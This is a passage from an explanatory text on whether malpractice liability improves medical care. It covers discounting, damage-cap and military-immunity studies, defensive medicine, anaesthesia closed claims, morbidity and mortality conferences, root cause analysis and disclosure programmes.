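Delay weakens deterrence even when the claim survives. In the opening section, a surgeon could spend $2,000 on preparation that halved the risk of a serious injury. If courts caught every careless injury and never blamed a careful surgeon, liability gave her a $10,000 incentive to prepare. Now suppose she would not have to pay for twenty years. Like most people, she counts a distant cost as less than an immediate one. If she discounts future money at rate *r* a year, a penalty *t* years away is worth

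*penalty / (1 + r)^t*

today. At a rate of 5%, the $10,000 shrinks to about $3,770, still enough to make preparation worthwhile. At 10% it shrinks to about $1,490, and she saves money by skimping.

The $10,000 also includes payment for injuries that would have happened anyway. If courts applied the causation requirement perfectly, the careless surgeon's incentive would be $5,000, which falls to about $1,880 when discounted over twenty years at 5%. That is too small to deter her, even at the lower discount rate, though $5,000 due at once easily would. Awards tend to rise with wages and medical costs, which offsets some of the discounting. But by then she may be retired, dead or insolvent, and insurance may pay in her place.

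A small incentive can be the right one, because if the injury itself takes twenty years to appear, preventing it is also worth less today than preventing an immediate one. Preparation prevents $5,000 of expected harm per operation. At a discount rate of 2%, which is closer to what a government might use for its citizens' health, preventing that harm is still worth about $3,360 today, so the surgeon ought to prepare. But if she discounts her own costs at 10%, she won't have enough financial reason to do so.

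Poor evidence reduces the incentive further. Suppose that after twenty years a court can judge whether the surgeon was careless no more accurately than a coin toss. The formula in the opening section then gives an incentive of $2,500 before discounting, and about $940 after discounting at 5%. A careful surgeon would also expect to pay $2,500 per operation, before discounting, for injuries that were not her fault. Ending liability before the evidence gets this bad loses little deterrence and spares careful surgeons much undeserved cost. But under a seven-year statute of repose, a surgeon who knows that her mistakes will take eight years to show has no financial reason to prepare, whatever her discount rate.

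## Testing whether the threat of liability improves work

At the claim rates found in New York, the surgeon in the opening section has a financial incentive of about $100 to take a precaution that costs her $2,000. Real surgeons may respond to lawsuits more or less than this calculation predicts. Ideally, researchers would exempt randomly chosen surgeons from lawsuits and compare their patients with everyone else's. Nobody has done this, so the evidence comes from places and periods in which the threat of lawsuits differed for other reasons.

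### Why the effect is hard to measure

The simplest test, comparing doctors who face many claims with doctors who face few, can mislead because careless doctors injure more patients, and injured patients sue. A county where surgeons are careless will have more injuries and more claims, so lawsuits will look useless or harmful there even if they prevented some injuries. Sage and Underhill found that 21 of the 37 studies in the main review of this subject measured liability risk at least partly by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which can rise because care is bad.

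A change in the law is a better test. In a method called difference-in-differences, researchers compare the change in patients' outcomes after a state limits lawsuits with the change over the same years in states that did not. Suppose injuries rise from 10 to 12 per 1,000 patients in a state that limits damages, and from 10 to 11 elsewhere. Researchers would attribute one of the two extra injuries per 1,000 patients to the new law. They assume that injuries would otherwise have risen equally in both places, which may be wrong because states tend to pass these laws when claims or premiums have been rising.

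Most of these laws also change only the size of awards. The most studied kind caps noneconomic damages, such as those for pain and suffering. A patient can still sue under a cap, and the surgeon still has to defend her work. A study that finds no effect from a cap is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if patients could not sue at all.

Quality is hard to measure too. Many studies count deaths, but most patients who die in hospital would have died even with excellent care. If 1% of deaths were preventable and a law prevented half of those, total deaths would fall by only 0.5%, which a study could easily miss. Studies can also find harm where there was none. Doctors who fear lawsuits may admit patients with mild symptoms. If they stop doing so after a cap on damages, the patients they still admit are sicker on average and do worse with the same care, so the cap appears to have harmed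 them.

### What 37 studies found

Mello and colleagues, in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, found 37 American studies from 1990 to November 2019 that compared liability risk with the quality of care and tried to adjust for other differences. Of these, 28 covered only hospital care. The table shows the results by type of outcome, and some studies appear in more than one row.

| Outcome | Studies | No evidence that liability improved it | Some evidence |
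|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as complications, screening and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The evidence in the last column is mostly weak. In one of the seven childbirth studies, Dhankhar and Khan ran 56 statistical tests. Two suggested that liability helped, and one suggested that it did harm. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about three significant results in either direction.

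A few studies found larger effects. Lakdawalla and Seabury estimated that doubling a county's jury malpractice awards per resident cut deaths from all causes by 2%. Mello and colleagues thought this surprisingly large, because medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths. If injuries caused 4% of deaths, for example, the larger awards would have to prevent half of those deaths. A study of emergency physicians found that their patient ratings were about 6.5 percentile points higher after they were sued, although patients may be rating a doctor's manner more than her skill.

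The review concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. It included too few studies of clinics and doctors' offices to support conclusions about them. The studies measured such different things that their estimates could not be pooled, so the review counted how many found an effect. Such a count treats a precise estimate of zero the same as a result from a study too small to detect an effect. Sage and Underhill add that many doctors do not know their state's malpractice law, so including studies of minor legal changes may have made liability look less effective than it is.

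### More injuries after damage caps

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). Zabinski and Black studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005. They measured safety with the federal Patient Safety Indicators, which use hospital billing records to identify probable mistakes, such as an accidental puncture during surgery.

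Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early version of the study in 2015 for Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship. In that version, preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the five states after the caps, compared with 26 states that had no caps during the period. The increase was gradual, which might explain why studies of the first year or two after a cap had missed it. Deaths did not clearly increase. The published paper makes a more cautious claim, that certain non-fatal injuries became more common.

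Engstrom was interested but not convinced. Billing records miss many injuries, and the authors conceded that something else might have changed in the five states at about the same time as the caps. With only five states, one local event, such as a change in how Texas hospitals recorded complications, could distort the result. She was also surprised that caps would matter so much when doctors pay so little of the cost of their mistakes.

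These are reasons for doubt, but none shows an error. Mello and colleagues examined a 2018 version of the study and called it an outlier, but the only obvious weakness they found was that it looked at just one kind of reform. For non-fatal injuries outside childbirth, 62 of the study's 93 tests pointed towards deterrence, far more than chance would produce. But the tests all rely on the same five states, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

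### Patients who cannot sue

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a setting in which some patients cannot sue. Active-duty American service members have no right to sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but family members treated there do, as do service members treated in civilian hospitals.

The researchers compared service members treated on and off base, and used other patients, who could sue in either place, to adjust for differences between the hospitals. Suppose a stay in a civilian hospital costs $10,000 for everyone, while a stay on base costs $9,800 for family members, who can sue, and $9,300 for service members, who can't. The researchers would attribute $200 of the service members' $700 saving to differences between the hospitals and the other $500 to immunity. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many service members into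 civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

Both methods produced similar results. The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to these patients, including in death rates and readmissions.

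The researchers call the evidence on spending "suggestive", and according to the summary, the evidence on health is not conclusive. Service members are healthier than most patients, so they may be more likely to survive a missed test. Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, whereas doctors paid for each test have another reason to order it.

### Defensive medicine and its cost

Extra tests of this kind are defensive medicine, which is care that doctors change to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient. *Medical Malpractice* (Bertoli and Grembi, 2017) distinguishes two forms. In positive defensive medicine, doctors order tests or treatments that don't improve care but make a claim less likely. In negative defensive medicine, they avoid risky patients or procedures, so some patients go without care that would have helped them.

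The military study puts the first form at about 5% of hospital spending. This is the best available estimate because the study compares liability with no liability. A cap on damages would presumably save less than removing liability. NBER's summary quotes the researchers as calling fear of lawsuits "a key determinant" of treatment patterns, but in an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they describe its effect on US health spending as limited.

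An increase in injuries too small to detect could outweigh the savings from abolishing liability. If a typical hospital stay costs $20,000, removing the right to sue would save $1,000 per stay. At $500,000 per serious injury, one extra injury in every 500 stays, an increase of 0.2 percentage points, would cancel that saving. In the 2018 version of their paper, Zabinski and Black estimated that caps raised the rate of preventable injuries by 0.16 percentage points, although most of those injuries would probably cost far less than $500,000.

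Fear of lawsuits does not always lead to more treatment. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, which also uses the military data, found signs that doctors performed more caesareans on women who could not sue. A model by Currie and MacLeod, which Bertoli and Grembi describe, offers an explanation. A patient can sue over an operation she did not need or over not getting one she needed. If surgeons already operate too often, the next patient in line is more likely to be harmed by having an operation than by going without one, so a greater threat of lawsuits should make surgeons operate less.

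Negative defensive medicine is harder to measure, because researchers must find patients whom doctors turned away. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?* looked at surgery for shoulder fractures. In states with lower liability, additional surgery was associated with more successful treatment but also more deaths. The researchers suggest that surgeons there may have operated on riskier patients. If so, liability protects some patients from dangerous operations but keeps others from getting useful ones. But states differ in many other ways, and the study did not show that liability caused the difference.

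### Can these findings all be true?

Most of the studies in the 2020 review could have missed the effect that Zabinski and Black found. Outside childbirth, most of them measured deaths, and accidental punctures and infections can increase without a noticeable change in the number of deaths.

The military study is harder to reconcile with theirs. If reducing awards leads to more injuries, removing liability should lead to more still, yet Frakes and Gruber found no increase in the same kind of safety indicators. This may be because some precautions protect everyone in a hospital. Service members can't sue a base hospital, but the family members it treats can, so it still has a reason to employ infection-control staff. The military study can detect a doctor ordering fewer tests for a soldier, but not the effect of a hospital spending less on safety for all its patients, which a study of caps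 might detect.

A hospital also has more money at stake than one surgeon. For a hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year and pays its own claims, an incentive of $100 per operation comes to $1 million a year. Any precaution that cost $80 per operation and prevented as much harm as the surgeon's $2,000 of preparation would save that hospital money. If a cap halved the incentive to $50, the precaution would cost the hospital more than it saved.

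This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Zabinski and Black may also be wrong about the caps, or the military study may have been unable to detect a small increase in injuries among healthy young adults.

Researchers disagree about which results support deterrence. Under joint and several liability, a patient injured by a doctor and a hospital together can collect all her damages from either one. Many states have limited each defendant's liability to its own share of the damages. Several studies found fewer complications in childbirth after such reforms. Mello and colleagues count this finding as evidence against deterrence, because the reform limits what a defendant may have to pay. Bertoli and Grembi regard the same reform as increasing the pressure on doctors, who can no longer rely on the hospital to pay their share, and on that view the finding supports deterrence.

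The latest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), covers more than 100 findings. It concludes that caps on noneconomic damages reduce the use of many services and do not generally harm patients. *The impact of tort reform on defensive medicine, quality of care* (Agarwal, Gupta and Gupta, 2019) reached much the same conclusion about caps from a smaller set of studies.

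The new review found less evidence of defensive testing than one might expect. Results for diagnostic services were mixed, and some studies found that caps increased their use. The review's conclusion about quality also deserves some caution. When half the studies of a policy show a benefit and half show no effect, Courtemanche and Garuccio infer that the policy helps in at least some cases. The same reasoning would also imply that caps do harm in at least some cases, because the stronger studies outside childbirth include two that found better outcomes, two that found worse ones and several that found no effect.

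The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and a hospital association paid for the research. Hospitals have an interest in caps, though the authors say the views are their own. According to the review, there is also little new evidence, because states made most of their reforms by 2005 and relatively few between 2010 and 2020. Most studies used methods that can give biased results when states change their laws in different years.

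The evidence makes it unlikely that changes in the size of awards have a large effect on deaths in hospital. A modest effect on less serious injuries is still possible. Changes to the standard of care may matter more than changes to awards, as Frakes and Jena found.

### Why doctors barely feel the penalty

Insurance removes most of the financial threat to an individual doctor. Awards rarely exceed the limits of a doctor's policy, and malpractice insurers, unlike car insurers, generally don't raise a customer's premium after a claim. Bertoli and Grembi note that doctors can also pass some of their premiums on to patients through higher fees.

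Insurers have a good reason not to base premiums on a doctor's record, because most records contain too little information. The surgeon who skimps on preparation for all 50 of her operations each year injures about one patient a year. At the New York rates, her insurer would expect to make one payment every 90 years, compared with one every 1,000 years for a colleague who prepares properly. Neither surgeon is likely to have a payment on her record when she retires.

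Real doctors face more claims than these invented surgeons. Studdert, Spittal and colleagues note in *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (2019) that a small group of doctors accounts for a disproportionate share of claims. Their claims records may be informative. But doctors with repeated claims were more likely than others to move to smaller practices, where there may be fewer colleagues to notice poor work.

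A lawsuit causes a doctor worry and takes up her time even if she has insurance. About 31% of American physicians have been sued at some point, according to survey data that Courtemanche and Garuccio cite, and over 70% of those suits ended without a payment. Bertoli and Grembi cite an estimate that the average doctor spends more than four years of a 40-year career with a claim open against her. The worry and lost time are penalties, but a careful doctor who is wrongly sued suffers them too.

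If an uninsured surgeon owns $200,000 and a court awards $500,000 against her, she can pay only $200,000. Her incentive to prepare falls from about $100 to $40, and the patient goes without the other $300,000. Compulsory insurance ensures that the patient gets paid, but it may leave the surgeon with less reason to be careful than she had without it. An insurer can restore some of that incentive by charging less to doctors who take precautions it can verify.

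Claims also give doctors a confusing signal, because most negligent injuries never lead to a claim and many claims involve no error. Doctors also complain that they don't know what the law requires in a particular case. Some errors are momentary lapses. A tired nurse who misreads a label has not weighed whether reading it properly is worth the effort, so a larger penalty would not have changed what she did.

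For these reasons, Mello and colleagues, like Sage and Underhill, favour enterprise liability, which makes the hospital or other organisation primarily responsible. Hospitals often pay their own claims or have premiums that reflect their past claims, and they can change equipment and staffing as well as urge people to be careful.

### What happened in anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is the best-known case in which malpractice claims seem to have made medicine safer. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists made up 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid to injured patients, and their premiums were rising fast. About two in 10,000 patients died under anaesthesia at the time, according to Medical Economics, a trade magazine.

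In 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect insurers' files on closed claims. Cheney (1999), who directed the project, describes its method in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*. Practising anaesthetists visited the insurers and summarised each file on a standard form, without recording any names. A file usually held the hospital record, statements from the staff and expert opinions. By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

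The files revealed patterns that would have been hard to see at one hospital. The first 900 claims included 14 involving young, healthy patients whose hearts suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Staff had managed the emergencies appropriately by the standards of the day, but six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. The researchers suspected that chest compressions could not push enough blood to the brain while the anaesthetic was relaxing the blood vessels. They advised doctors to give adrenaline early, and later reports supported that advice.

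Breathing problems turned out to cause much more harm. Patients were getting too little air, or doctors had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Two new devices could reveal these mistakes before they killed anyone. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. The society used the project's findings when it wrote standards requiring such monitoring.

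The share of claims involving death or brain damage then fell from 56% in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s. APSF's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* reports that anaesthesia's share of claim costs at one large insurer, St. Paul, fell from about 11% to 3.6%.

These figures don't show how far the death rate fell, because nobody knew how many anaesthetics the doctors in the project had given. The share of claims for severe injuries can also fall because patients file more claims for minor ones. But premiums fell too, which Cheney takes as a sign that severe injuries became rarer.

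The pattern of claims suggests that the new monitors caused much of the improvement. Claims for inadequate ventilation fell, and claims for tubes in the gullet fell by less. The monitors help to detect both problems. Claims for injuries from difficult intubation, where the doctor struggles to get the tube in, stayed about the same, and we wouldn't expect monitors to prevent those. If anaesthetists had simply become more careful because they feared lawsuits, we would expect all three kinds of claim to have fallen. But a review of past claims can't prove that the monitors caused the improvement, and OpenAnesthesia mentions better training, safer drugs and the profession's own emphasis on safety as other possible causes.

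The claims data probably deserve less credit than the monitors. The data were the only substantial national evidence the society had, and they showed which injuries to tackle first, but Cheney does not argue that the society needed them to write its standards. The researchers needed the files that lawsuits had produced, though a no-fault compensation scheme that investigated each injury might have produced similar ones.

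Fear of lawsuits also played a part in this, but mainly by affecting the profession as a whole. An anaesthetist who became more careful could not expect her own premium to fall. But insurers charged anaesthetists more than most other doctors, so all of them stood to gain if the specialty became safer, and their society could organise that. Doctors in other specialties also faced lawsuits, yet a risk-management consultant told Medical Economics that their claims would drop dramatically if they followed the anaesthetists' example, which implies that the threat alone had not been enough.

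Some insurers also rewarded precautions directly. APSF's *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* describes an Alabama insurer that, from 1990, cut premiums by 20% for anaesthetists who agreed to use both monitors and document their use. This gave each doctor a certain and immediate reward in place of the remote threat of being sued. The discount may not have been essential, since a Colorado insurer that issued guidelines without one also reported fewer claims.

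Learning from claims is slow, because a file reaches the database only after the claim has closed. It also requires someone to work out how the injury happened. The project found many claims for nerve damage in the arm in patients whom staff seemed to have positioned and padded correctly. Nobody knew what caused those injuries, so in 1999 Cheney did not expect them to become less common.

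## Reviewing harm inside hospitals

A hospital can start learning from an injury within days, while staff still remember what happened, instead of waiting for a malpractice claim to close. In many hospitals, clinicians hold regular morbidity and mortality conferences to discuss deaths and complications among their own patients. Many also use root cause analysis, in which a small team investigates the underlying causes of a harmful event and proposes changes. Both are meant to protect later patients, so they should be judged by whether the hospital becomes safer.

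### From Codman to the modern conference

Ernest Codman, an early twentieth-century Boston surgeon, thought a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if not, why. He called this the End Result System. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* credits him as the first to record and review complications systematically. Morbidity and mortality conferences became a regular part of surgical departments in the same period, and American training programmes for doctors have had to hold them since 1983.

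Most conferences cover far fewer patients than Codman intended. Orlander and Fincke (2003), in *Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, surveyed American training programmes in internal medicine. Of those that replied, 90% held a conference, but most met monthly and discussed three patients or fewer each time. Organisers chose cases mainly for unexpected bad outcomes and teaching value.

A conference, like any review that starts from harm, misses careless work that turns out well. Bernstein (2016), an orthopaedic surgeon, points out that a doctor could forget to prescribe preventive treatment for blood clots many times before a patient gets one. Conferences also miss errors whose harm appears late. Codman's follow-up would have caught some of these late harms, but not errors that never hurt anyone.

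At a morbidity and mortality conference, a doctor presents the case, colleagues discuss it, and somebody should make sure that any agreed change happens. Departments disagree about the main purpose. *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies* (Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues, 2015) surveyed the directors of American programmes, of whom 35% named discussing bad outcomes, 31% finding faults in the system and 17% finding errors in doctors' thinking. Whatever the purpose, everyone in the room usually knows how the patient fared, which invites hindsight bias.

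### How often doctors call an error an error

For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues sent trained observers to conferences at four teaching hospitals in 2000 and 2001. The observers noted whether an error had harmed each patient, whether the doctors discussed it as an error, and whether they attributed it to a particular cause.

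| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases presented | 100 | 232 |
| Average time per case | 34 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Share of time spent on audience discussion | 15% | 37% |
| Cases in which care had harmed the patient | 37% | 72% |
| Harmful errors that doctors discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Harmful errors that doctors attributed to a cause | 38% | 79% |

The internists spent nearly three times as long on each case as the surgeons, but they gave 43% of that time to invited speakers. They discussed fewer than half of their harmful errors as errors. UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003) estimates that someone who attended regularly would hear roughly 44 errors discussed a year in surgery and seven in internal medicine. The errors internists discussed were also more likely to be someone else's. Four of their ten cases involved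 other specialists, such as radiologists or surgeons, compared with 9 of 80 in surgery.

The researchers suspected that rules explained much of the difference. Surgical training programmes, unlike those in internal medicine, had to discuss every death and complication each week, so surgeons had less freedom to pick comfortable cases. But even in surgery, the people leading the discussion rarely said outright that they were discussing an error or admitted having made one.

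The results for internal medicine rest on only 21 errors, and the observers had to decide what counted as an error, which reviewers often disagree about. The study is also old, and Robert Wachter, who ran the medical service at one of the hospitals, said in 2003 that the conferences had already made many of the changes the researchers wanted.

### What conferences change

A department can discuss its errors openly and still repeat them. *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum* reports that conferences held to discuss errors rarely change how a hospital works. It cites a survey in which only half of American internal medicine programmes had a process for following up errors identified at their conferences.

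No study has shown definitively that morbidity and mortality conferences achieve their aims. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* explains that researchers can't separate the effect of a meeting from everything else that influences deaths and complications. Samost-Williams, Rosen and Hannenberg (2023), in *Perioperative team-based morbidity and mortality conferences*, reviewed studies of conferences for whole surgical teams and found that these conferences generally improved safety and education. But they found few studies, and some of the benefits were only participants' impressions. They also found that the more successful conferences produced clear tasks, and that participants later learned what had come of them.

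In *From Reporting to Improving*, Tsamasiotis, Fiard and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff at a large French teaching hospital about its safety culture, meaning their shared attitudes to safety and error. Some staff took part in conferences or in experience feedback committees, which meet monthly, choose one reported event and have a trained colleague investigate it. These 571 people rated the hospital higher than the other 886 respondents did on six of twelve aspects, including whether it learned from errors and avoided punishing people for them. The overall difference was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

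The meetings may not have caused even that difference, since people who already cared about safety may have been more likely to join them. Only 30.5% of eligible staff answered the survey. Participants also gave lower ratings than other staff for management's support for safety, perhaps because investigating problems shows people how little managers do about them. The survey measured attitudes, which a hospital can improve without injuring fewer patients.

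Time limits how much these groups can investigate. François, Lecoanet and colleagues (2018), in *Experience feedback committees*, studied 20 such committees at a French hospital. In one year the committees looked at 1,707 events, fully analysed 91 (about one in 19), and agreed on 206 corrective actions.

### One medication error, step by step

Engineers developed root cause analysis to investigate industrial accidents. According to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a guide on a US government website, the body that accredits most American hospitals has required it since 1997 for very serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. A good analysis usually finds several causes. PSNet describes a patient who had a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The investigators looked beyond the nurse who sent her without a consent form and found 17 separate errors,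 including a scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number.

Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost (2008), in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine*, describe a simpler case. A patient needed pain-relieving drugs through an epidural line, a thin tube into the space around the spinal cord. A nurse mistakenly connected the tubing to a line in a vein, which sent a potentially lethal anaesthetic into the patient's blood.

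*RCA2* (2015), the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide to improving these investigations, gives detailed instructions that a hospital could apply to this case. Some details below are invented to show how.

A team of four to six people starts with a timeline of when the bag of medicine arrived, when the nurse connected it, and when someone noticed the mistake. They visit the room, examine the tubing and compare each event with what should have happened. Nobody involved in the error joins the team, because they might steer colleagues away from their own part in it or demand excessive precautions out of guilt.

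One or two members then interview the nurse, without her supervisor present, to learn why connecting that line made sense to her at the time. She might explain that the two lines hung side by side, that the tubing fitted both, and that she was covering for an absent colleague. The team also interviews the patient and other nurses who do the same work.

Next, the team writes causal statements, each linking a cause to its effect and to the event. The guide requires the team to identify an earlier cause for every human error, so "The nurse connected the wrong line" is not enough. A better statement is that the epidural tubing fitted the intravenous line, so a busy nurse could join them without noticing, which made it more likely that the drug would enter a vein. A separate statement would cover her workload.

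The team then proposes actions and grades them by how little they rely on people remembering to do the right thing.

| Action | Grade | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain nurses to use the equipment | Weaker | Each nurse remembers the training |
| Put warning labels on the tubing | Weaker | The nurse reads the label |
| Introduce a checklist for connecting lines | Intermediate | The nurse uses the checklist |
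| Provide extra staff at busy times | Intermediate | The hospital keeps paying for them |
| Buy epidural tubing that cannot fit an intravenous line | Stronger | The hospital stocks the right tubing |

Finally, one named person takes responsibility for each action, with a deadline and a way to measure it. A process measure shows whether the hospital carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. For retraining, the hospital could count the nurses who attended, but that wouldn't show that patients were safer. For the new tubing, someone could test it by trying to connect it to an intravenous line.

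### Retraining or redesign

The real team found flaws in the design of the epidural catheter but thought fixing them was beyond its scope, so it recommended re-educating staff. Wu and colleagues write that nobody felt confident the hospital had become safer.

Suppose nurses at a hospital misconnect an epidural line once a year on average, and retraining permanently halves each nurse's error rate. If a fifth of the nurses leave each year and their replacements don't get the training, only about half of the trained nurses remain after three years. The hospital can then expect three misconnections every four years, compared with four before the retraining. Tubing that doesn't fit the wrong connector would prevent nearly all of them, whoever was on duty.

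The hospital would also find it hard to tell whether the retraining had worked. If misconnections happen once a year on average, there is a 37% chance of a year without any even if the retraining changed nothing, so a manager could easily mistake one such year for proof of success.

The same mistake was happening elsewhere. Wu and colleagues report that the US Pharmacopeia, which collected reports of medication errors, had received 1,600 reports since 1999 of epidural drugs connected to intravenous lines. More than 6,000 American hospitals used epidural pain relief, and each could retrain its own nurses. Changing the device would be more effective and might cost less in total, but a single hospital has little influence over manufacturers. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed that hospitals, professional societies and manufacturers agree on new designs. An international standard published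 in 2016 now specifies connectors for epidural and spinal lines that are designed not to fit intravenous ones.

### What investigators usually recommend

Root cause analyses in hospitals often lead to weak recommendations. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) examined 302 analyses from a large academic hospital in New York State between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 included any proposed solution. The most common types of solution were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of existing policy (15.2%). The paper's abstract reports 731 solutions and its results section reports 499, but only 499 matches the reported average of 4.7 for each of the 106 analyses.

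After surgeons left a sponge inside one patient, the investigators concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". They blamed human error and proposed reminding staff of the policy. The hospital kept finding objects left in patients throughout the eight years, even though it analysed each case. It performed about 35,000 operations a year and might have had more such cases without the analyses. But reminding staff of a policy that has just failed is unlikely to help much.

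The pattern was more extreme in Hong Kong. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, graded all 760 recommendations in 214 reports from the city's public hospitals. They rated 626 (82%) as weak, 116 (15%) as medium and 18 (2%) as strong. Training and education made up 61% of the total. Two reviewers graded the recommendations separately and agreed with a kappa of 0.65, much higher than the 0.2 found for negligence in Utah and Colorado. It seems easier to judge whether a recommendation is weak than whether a doctor was negligent.

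Investigators can diagnose a problem correctly and still recommend a weak fix. Wu's team understood that the equipment was badly designed and still recommended retraining. In Hong Kong, investigators attributed 49% of the causes they found to system factors such as equipment, communication or training, yet strong recommendations were very rare. Better investigators alone would not have solved this, because a hospital team can organise a class next week, whereas new equipment takes money and the approval of people outside the team.

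Some of the Hong Kong reports also analysed causes poorly. Investigators attributed 46% of causes to staff behaviour, and often wrote that someone had violated a policy when they had forgotten a step. They didn't ask why the step was easy to forget. Kwok and colleagues note that the hospital authority had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009.

These grades predict how well an action should work, and neither study tested whether the actions reduced injuries. In two studies of American veterans' hospitals that Wu and colleagues cite, staff had fully carried out between 61% and 68% of the recommended actions. Each analysis takes an estimated 20 to 90 hours of staff time, but Wu and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study of whether the method makes patients safer.

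Some later evidence is more encouraging. PSNet cites a 2013 study in which veterans' hospitals that did fewer than four root cause analyses had higher rates of adverse events than those that did more. However, a well-run hospital may both do more analyses and injure fewer patients for other reasons.

### Attempts at reform

The National Patient Safety Foundation renamed root cause analysis "root cause analysis and action" because it thought hospitals were treating the analysis as the goal. Under its guidelines, every review should produce at least one action of intermediate or greater strength. The chief executive should approve each action or explain in writing why not, and staff and patients should hear what the team found. A review should start within 72 hours and finish within 45 days.

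The guidelines also change which events a hospital investigates. Most hospitals investigate only after serious harm, but the foundation wants them to consider how bad an event could plausibly have been and how often it might happen. In one of its examples, a patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face but has no fracture. The harm is minor, but the event gets a full review because a similar fall could kill someone. The choice of cases then depends less on luck, and hospitals have more events to learn from, since the foundation says that near misses happen 10 to 300 times as often as the injuries they could have caused.

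A hospital could follow these rules without becoming much safer, for example by adding a checklist to every report to meet the requirement for an intermediate action. The foundation also grades "tangible involvement by leadership" as a stronger action, although such involvement does not physically prevent a nurse from connecting the wrong line. The grading system comes from decades of safety engineering in other industries, which is a good reason to try it, but hospitals still need to measure what happens after a change.

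England's National Health Service has gone further in reducing the number of full investigations. Its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in 2022, replaced rules that had required a full investigation of every serious incident. Each organisation now plans which kinds of incident to study in depth and can use shorter reviews for others, although some deaths still require an investigation. If a hospital has already investigated ten similar falls, it may do better to spend its time preventing the next one than investigating an eleventh. But hospitals could also use this added discretion to avoid awkward cases. Fewer investigations will make patients safer only if hospitals use the time they save to carry out stronger actions.

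### Candour and liability

American states generally have a peer-review privilege, which keeps the records of internal reviews out of malpractice trials so that the threat of lawsuits doesn't silence staff. A 2005 federal law gives similar protection to safety information that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations. The protection usually covers the reviewers' discussions and conclusions but not the underlying facts. A patient can still obtain her medical record, and her lawyer can question the staff involved under oath.

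Because of privilege, a patient may never see the best account of what happened to her. In 2004, Florida's voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to hospitals' records of adverse incidents.

The case for privilege depends on whether it makes people more candid. The study by Pierluissi and colleagues suggests that privilege alone isn't enough to make doctors candid. According to UCSF, the law protected morbidity and mortality conferences from use in malpractice claims, yet the internists discussed only about half of their harmful errors as errors. The surgeons, who also had reason to fear lawsuits, were much more open. Habit, embarrassment and the rules about which cases to present probably mattered too. The study can't show how candid either group would have been without legal protection.

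Staff may also fear their employer more than a lawsuit. The National Patient Safety Foundation therefore says a hospital must never use a review's findings to punish anyone. It says managers should handle crimes, patient abuse, drunkenness or drug use, and deliberately unsafe acts outside the safety review. The nurse who connected the wrong line could speak freely, but would have faced a disciplinary process for doing it on purpose.

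Some hospitals have tried to reduce the conflict by telling patients about errors before they sue. Under a disclosure-and-compensation programme, the hospital tells the patient what happened, investigates, and explains what it found. It apologises and offers money if the care was substandard. Otherwise, it explains why the care was reasonable and defends any claim.

Telling patients that negligence injured them could be expensive for hospitals. In the New York figures, only about 15 of every 1,000 patients injured by negligence made a claim. If a hospital told all 1,000 and just one in ten asked for compensation, it would face 100 claims. But it would avoid some of the legal costs, which came to 54 cents for every dollar paid to patients in the closed-claims study.

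The University of Michigan's hospitals began such a programme in 2001, and the feared surge in claims did not happen. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims per patient had fallen by about a third, that lawsuits had fallen by more than half, and that claims closed sooner. But their study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals, which did use comparison hospitals, found that claims or legal costs improved at some of the four and worsened at none.

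These results suggest that hospitals can be more honest with patients without facing more lawsuits. They don't show whether patients became safer, because claims can fall when hospitals treat injured patients better as well as when fewer patients are injured. For example, a hospital that apologised and paid promptly whenever an epidural line was misconnected would still need to change the tubing to prevent further misconnections.

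## Inspecting finished audits

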